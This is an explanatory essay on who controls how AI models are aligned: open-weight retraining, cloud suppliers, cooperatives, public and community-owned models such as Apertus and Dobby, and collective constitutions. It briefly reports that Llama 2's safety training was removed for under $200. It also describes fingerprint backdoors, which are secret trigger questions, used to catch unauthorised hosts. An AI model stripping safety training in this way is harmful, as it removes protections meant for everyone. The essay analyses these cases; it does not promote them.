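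Retraining a model takes far less money than building one. *Propaganda is all you need* retrained OpenAI's GPT-2, an old model with published weights, on Trotskyist texts. It then measured the distance between words in the model's internal representation, where closer words should have more similar meanings. The distance between "fascism" and "capitalism" fell from 2,199 to 385, while that between "communism" and "authoritarianism" rose from 1,523 to 5,345. The paper admits that the words were cherry-picked, so the numbers don't show that GPT-2 had become a consistent Trotskyist. But one person could alter a large company's model without the company's permission.

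Safety researchers have good reason to worry about retraining, which can remove a rule that protects everybody as easily as one that serves only the owner. In 2023 Pranav Gade and colleagues removed the safety training from one of Meta's Llama 2 models for less than $200.

The first owner also keeps some influence. The text it chose for early training affects what the model knows, and brief retraining leaves much of that knowledge in place. A licence can restrict what people do with the weights. Meta's licence for Llama requires a company to ask for permission if its services had more than 700 million monthly users when the model came out. The clause affects only Meta's largest rivals, and Meta would have to enforce it in court.

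Running a large model is a bigger obstacle than obtaining it. R1 has 671 billion weights, which take up 671 gigabytes at one byte each. Just holding them in memory requires nine AI chips with 80 gigabytes each. The insurer could afford that for its claims, but to serve a hundred million people it would need data centres, which few companies have.

### Renting someone else's computers

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, argued in its 2025 report *Artificial Power* that AI strengthens the firms that already dominate cloud computing. Microsoft, Amazon and Google have invested in newer AI companies and also sell them the computing they depend on. In November 2025 Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, and Anthropic agreed to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic taps IPO lawyers as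 it races towards listing ahead of OpenAI* (2025). An investor newsletter, Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, puts Anthropic's commitment to Amazon's cloud at more than $100 billion. It also describes a reported contract under which Anthropic rents computing from xAI for $1.25 billion a month. If that is accurate, Claude partly depends on machines owned by xAI, which makes the competing model Grok.

Cloud companies sometimes cut customers off. In September 2025 Microsoft disabled services for an Israeli military intelligence unit after *The Guardian* reported that the unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' telephone calls on Microsoft's cloud. A supplier could in principle use the threat of a cutoff to pressure a model owner, for example to make its model stop recommending a rival's products, but there is no public evidence that any supplier has done so. Suppliers can also depend on model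 owners, because one that has built data centres for a single enormous customer would lose a great deal by driving that customer away.

A cloud company can stop a model from running, but it needs the owner's cooperation to change how the model answers. Anthropic reduces the risk of a shutdown by renting from several suppliers, whereas a small firm with a retrained copy of R1 may have only one.

The insurer could avoid relying on either the model owner or the cloud company by running an open model on its own machines. The insurer would then decide what retraining rewarded, and no supplier could train the agent to mention the right to appeal without the insurer's consent. Control would have passed to the company that the clerks and householders were already dealing with.

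## Whether other owners would align models differently

Many critics of AI companies want different owners, such as workers or the public, to control models. This would help only if the new owners decided how models are aligned and had less use for obedient agents.

The economists Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart defined ownership in 1986 as the right to decide whatever a contract leaves open. Instructions for an AI model also leave many decisions open. A reform that pays people part of a model's profits but leaves these decisions to the people who make them now is unlikely to change what the model writes.

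In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) make a very general case for new owners, arguing that AI developed in an economy organised around growth can't be expected to serve human wellbeing or the environment. They suggest turning the main AI laboratories into not-for-profits with collective ownership. They also worry that such an economy would train AI to pursue exponential growth as its own goal. This is less convincing, because companies train an AI claims agent to satisfy customers, not to raise GDP. Their point about incentives is stronger, since laboratories that compete for profit will build the agents employers want to buy. But OpenAI began as a non-profit and turned to investors to pay for computers. Changing a laboratory's legal form won't remove the pressure to make a profit unless the money comes from a source other than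 investors.

### A share of the profits

AI companies have themselves proposed sharing some of the income. In *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age* (April 2026), OpenAI suggested a public wealth fund that would give every American a stake in the growth AI brings. Anthropic had listed national wealth funds among its policy ideas in October 2025.

A tenth of Anthropic was worth about $127 billion at the first day's closing price. If such a fund owned that stake and paid out 4 per cent of its value annually, each of roughly 340 million Americans would receive about $15 a year. The fund would have to be enormous to replace a clerk's salary.

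The fund might also have little say. Even a fund that bought all of Anthropic's public shares couldn't outvote the founders. Norway's wealth fund, which owned just over 1 per cent of Tesla, voted in November 2025 against a pay package for Elon Musk worth up to $1 trillion, but more than 75 per cent of the votes were in favour. When the US government acquired almost 10 per cent of the chipmaker Intel in August 2025, it took no board seat and agreed to vote with the board on most matters. By contrast, OpenAI's foundation appoints the company's directors despite its minority stake.

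Even a fund with control might want obedient agents. If leaving out the right to appeal attracted more insurers, every citizen's payment would rise slightly, while a few householders would lose thousands of dollars.

### When workers or customers own the firm

If the ten clerks owned the insurer, they would probably want the agent too, because it could take over the dull claims. But they would decide how to use the time it saves, and could vote to work half the week, whereas outside shareholders might dismiss five of them.

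Competition limits this choice. If ten clerks each earn 20 a year and an agent that does half their work costs 40, a rival that dismisses five clerks spends 140. To match that, the cooperative would have only 100 left for its ten members after paying for the agent. Each would earn 10 for half the hours, so their hourly pay would stay the same but their yearly income would halve.

O'Neill and colleagues expect a broader shift to cooperatives to reduce job losses from automation. Some evidence supports this. In 2006, the economists John Pencavel, Luigi Pistaferri and Fabiano Schivardi found that pay in Italian worker cooperatives was about 14 per cent lower and more variable than in conventional firms, but employment was more stable. Owning the firm seems to let workers share losses instead of concentrating them on those who are dismissed.

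Customers can own an insurer as well. In a mutual company the policyholders are the members, so the householder with the burst pipe is formally one of the owners. But if one member in twenty makes a claim each year, the other nineteen gain from lower payouts. They might still want claims handled fairly because they could need to make one later, though few will ever read the agent's instructions. State Farm, the largest home insurer in the United States, is a mutual. In 2025, California's regulator opened an examination of how the company's subsidiary there handled wildfire claims.

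Some cooperatives already own AI systems. Transkribus, a system that reads historical handwriting, belongs to a European cooperative with more than 200 members, many of them archives, libraries and universities. The members share a specialised need that a fairly small model can meet. A cooperative training a rival to Claude would have to raise billions, probably from outsiders who would expect something in return.

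A less drastic reform gives workers seats on the board. Senator Bernie Sanders has long proposed letting workers elect 45 per cent of the directors of large American companies. The best evidence on smaller minorities comes from Germany, where stock corporations once had to give workers a third of the seats. In August 1994 a reform removed this duty for new corporations with fewer than 500 employees but kept it for existing ones. In *Labor in the Boardroom*, Jäger, Schoefer and Heining (2021) compared corporations formed shortly before the reform with those formed shortly after. As a check, they made the same comparison among limited liability companies, which the reform didn't affect.

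NBER's *Worker Representation on Company Boards Raises Investment* (2020) reports that giving workers seats on company boards had no effect on labour's share of income or on wages, even in firms that could adjust wages easily. Firms with worker directors did invest more. Their long-term capital stocks were 40 to 50 per cent larger than those of firms without worker directors, with no sign of lower profits for shareholders. An earlier version of the study also found more capital per worker and less outsourcing.

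These results should reassure investors who fear that worker directors would cut a firm's investment in equipment. They are less encouraging for anyone who hopes that such directors would keep AI agents out, since the firms bought more capital. But most of that capital was machinery and buildings, which may have made workers more useful instead of replacing them. Shareholders' representatives could also outvote the worker directors, who were a minority.

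### A model built with public money

Economists have a reason to expect a state to run a laboratory differently from a private company. Oliver Hart, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny argued in 1997 that private contractors have strong incentives to cut costs, even in ways that harm aspects of quality the contract doesn't mention. Public managers gain less from either cutting costs or improving the service.

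Switzerland's Apertus model is a fairly good example of how a different owner might make different choices. ETH Zurich, EPFL and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) built it on a public supercomputer and published its weights, code and training data. According to *Apertus* (2025), the project's technical report, the team excluded material from providers that had opted out of AI training, along with sources whose licences were restrictive or unclear. In a test on the smaller version of the model, filtering the fine-tuning data by licence lowered the average score across 13 benchmarks from 0.443 to 0.417. The team accepted the lower score, which a company competing with rivals would have found harder to do.

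The team chose the model's values through a Swiss AI Charter, which The Decoder's *Swiss AI Initiative introduces Apertus as a fully open language model* traces to constitutional values such as neutrality and consensus-building. In outline, the alignment stage worked like this:

1. An existing model sorted prompts into ordinary questions and controversial ones, whose answers depend on a person's ideology.
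2. A ready-made reward model scored answers to about 380,000 ordinary prompts.
3. For 72,698 controversial prompts, a language model acted as judge and scored the answers by how well they followed the charter.
4. The team trained Apertus towards the answers that scored well.

The charter therefore governed about 16 per cent of the prompts at this stage. The sorting was rough, matching volunteers' labels 73 per cent of the time, and the volunteers agreed unanimously on only 52 per cent of items. Models from Meta and the Chinese company Alibaba also generated many of the candidate answers, so some of those companies' choices may have carried over into a public model.

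These decisions passed to researchers at public institutions, not to Swiss voters. Andrea-Emilio Rizzoli, who directs an AI institute in Lugano, says in USI's *Apertus* that the developers wanted answers in line with the principles of Swiss democracy and checked responses for this. A presentation published by CSCS (2026) includes "communal red-teaming" in the release cycle. Red-teaming means trying to provoke a model into bad answers, and doing it communally could give outsiders more influence.

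None of this makes Apertus a less compliant worker. EPFL's *Apertus 1.5* promotes the new version's stronger instruction following and better tool use, much as a company would. The canton of Ticino uses the model to translate sensitive documents without a commercial supplier, and a government translator has as much reason to worry about it as about any other system. The licence also allows anyone, including an insurer, to adapt the model. Imanol Schlag, one of the project's leaders, says that Apertus isn't meant to compete with private companies' frontier models, so the project has not faced the pressures that shape those models.

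A state can also use software against its citizens, even when no shareholder profits. From the mid-2010s, Australian ministers seeking savings used an automated scheme, later known as Robodebt, to reclaim welfare payments. It assumed that people had earned their yearly income in equal fortnightly amounts, so those with irregular work appeared to owe money. Staff had previously investigated such cases by hand. The government conceded in 2019 that a debt calculated this way was unlawful, and in 2020 it promised to refund 721 million Australian dollars.

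Public ownership can also remove a useful check on the government. Anthropic could refuse the Defense Department's demands because it was a separate company. If the government had owned Claude, the refusal would have had to come from a court, Congress or the laboratory's staff.

### A laboratory owned by many countries

O'Neill and colleagues observe that everyone on Earth has a stake in AI, not just the employees of a few companies. They therefore also consider an international laboratory modelled on CERN, the European centre for particle physics. Its member states would decide what to train, how quickly to proceed and what to release.

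CERN's founding convention of 1953 rules out work for military requirements and requires the organisation to publish its results. No single government can rewrite that treaty, whereas Google could drop its pledge on weapons without asking anyone. An AI laboratory founded by a similar treaty could also ease the race between companies if its member governments agreed to stop their own companies from taking part.

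Governments would find it hard to agree on less obedient agents, because most want higher productivity and many employ clerks themselves. Publishing the results would also let every insurer use the agents. People can agree that AI companies shouldn't own the technology but want opposite things from the next owner. For example, O'Neill and colleagues quote Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, as saying it is foolish to leave superintelligence to a start-up, but he wanted a US government project that would beat China.

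### Models that belong to a community

Tyagi and Viswanath (2025), in *Training AI to be Loyal*, propose that the community that builds a model should own it, choose its values and control some of its functions. They work at Sentient, which develops AI using methods from cryptocurrency. The main difficulty is keeping control of the model, and getting paid for its use, while sharing the weights.

They propose hiding "fingerprints" in the model, which are secret questions paired with unusual answers. A company that wants to host the model signs an agreement, leaves a deposit and asks permission for each query. Testers pose as ordinary users and ask the secret questions. The host loses its deposit if its model gives the paired answer to a query it had no permission to run. A host that skips permission for one query in ten has about an 88 per cent chance ($1 - 0.9^{20}$) of being caught within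 20 tests. Each fingerprint works only once, so the method needs a great many. Oh and colleagues report ways to embed tens of thousands.

They accept that retraining easily breaks alignment, so they rely on the same deposit to protect the community's values. The deposit deters a host that has signed the agreement, but not someone who obtains a leaked copy and has left no deposit.

Their first model, Dobby, is a version of Meta's Llama retrained to favour personal freedom and cryptocurrency. They trained it to keep these views even when a user asks it to pretend it has lost its savings and explain why Bitcoin is a scam. This would poorly serve a user who wanted the case against Bitcoin, and users may not belong to the community. By contrast, xAI told Grok to stop consulting its owner's opinions.

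In the full design, members' influence over the model's values would depend on their financial stake. If a thousand people held one unit each and an investor held 1,500, the investor could outvote them all, as in an ordinary company. A community of data workers could in principle use the same tools to own a model they had trained, but those who rate answers for a few dollars a day would need votes that didn't depend on money.

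### Asking the public without giving it control

In 2023, Anthropic tried to let the public choose a model's values while keeping ownership of the model. With the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, it recruited 1,002 American adults, who could propose rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports that they contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

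The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive statements and ones they considered irrelevant, which left 275. To choose among these, they used voting patterns to divide participants into two opinion groups and gave each statement a score:

$$\text{score} = p_A \times p_B$$

Here $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the estimated shares of each group that agree with a statement. If 90 per cent of one group and 80 per cent of the other agree, the statement scores 0.72, just below the effective threshold of 0.723. The researchers reached that threshold by taking the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, as many as in Anthropic's own constitution.

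*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the process as a kind of majority rule. The formula is stricter than majority rule because either group can block a statement. It gives less protection to a small minority spread across both groups, as insurance clerks presumably are.

The resulting model showed less social bias on nine measures than one trained on Anthropic's constitution, and did equally well on tests of language and mathematics. It tended to reframe contentious topics positively instead of refusing to answer. Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of whether the model followed its constitution, and *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had yet investigated how far such models follow each principle.

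The organisers' power is clearest in the statements they excluded. They rejected the statement that AI should report illegal activity because a chatbot couldn't do so. An agent with access to email could, and an insurer's staff and customers might welcome that.

Anthropic later added one principle from the project, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution it used for Claude 3. *Chain of Alignment* (2024) followed, combining the public's wishes with rules from experts. In August 2025 OpenAI compared its Model Spec with the views of more than 1,000 people around the world and changed parts of the spec. At both companies, participants advised, but the company decided what to adopt.

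### Morozov and Benanav on socialism and AI

Writers on the left disagree about whether better decision-making would be enough to align models differently. In *Socialism After AI*, published in The Ideas Letter, Evgeny Morozov objects that socialists treat technology as neutral equipment that new owners can use for better goals. A chatbot's friendly conversation, scraped training text and metered price all reflect commercial choices, which a new owner would inherit. People also discover what they value by using such tools, so no assembly can settle the right values beforehand. Morozov wants many well-resourced experiments. For example, a city might maintain open models trained on public documents for its schools, clinics and housing offices, under rules set by residents.

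Morozov mainly criticises Aaron Benanav's plan for an economy that pursues several goals at once. People would spend credits, while firms would trade in points they couldn't turn into personal income or save for future investment. Elected Investment Boards representing workers, consumers and the wider society, with technical experts, would decide which large projects to fund. Morozov imagines a board that requires AI to be fair, private and energy-efficient, and a public that still feels it was designed without their say.

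In *A Real Political Economy of Technology*, published in The Ideas Letter, Benanav replies that Morozov ignores scarcity. A school could try existing AI tools without asking a board, but a custom system for a whole district might cost 20 to 30 million points of a 100 million education budget, and someone has to decide what to give up for it. He says the boards would choose between rival projects, not abstract values, and that people would revise their values as they saw the results. He would put green energy ahead of generative AI, partly because companies kept announcing AI agents without delivering them. That reason has dated quickly, but his argument about scarcity doesn't depend on it.

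In *The Socialist Charcuterie Board* (2026), Morozov complains that values lose their meaning on the way from a distant committee to the people who live with them, though he denies opposing collective institutions. He adds that firms under Benanav's plan would still have budgets and could still fail, so they would pursue even care and sustainability efficiently. He also thinks the plan offers nothing people would fight for, whereas capitalism offers them a sense of creating something. He admits he has no blueprint of his own.

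Benanav is much clearer about which decision would change hands. A firm without shareholders could keep clerks because they treat householders better. But Morozov is right that a firm with a fixed budget would still save money by replacing them. Morozov's own proposal has the same problem, because a city could use its local model to replace housing officers, and residents might vote for this if it lowered their taxes.

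According to The Ideas Letter, a third contributor, Leif Weatherby, argues that executives are AI's natural target because company boards, like AI, turn data into decisions. Morozov answers that a modern chief executive's real work is persuading people to invest.

### Rules for whoever owns the model

If new owners would often want the same agents, it may be simpler to regulate the current owners than to replace them. A law could require every rejection letter to explain how to appeal, whoever owned the insurer or the model. Since January 2025, California has required a doctor or another qualified professional, not AI alone, to make the decision whenever a health insurer refuses treatment as medically unnecessary. That protects patients and keeps a human step in the process, which gives the people who perform it some leverage. The 2026 bill to pause data centre construction, which Sanders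 co-sponsored, would put pressure on AI companies without taking them over. O'Neill and colleagues' preference for specialised tools over autonomous agents could also become law while the companies stayed private.

Rules depend on someone foreseeing the problem. An insurer required to mention appeals could have its agent do so in the last line of a four-page letter. An owner that cared about householders could correct this quickly, whereas a regulator would need complaints, evidence and perhaps a court case. But a rule also binds an insurer that has downloaded and retrained an open model, which changing the owner of one laboratory would not do.
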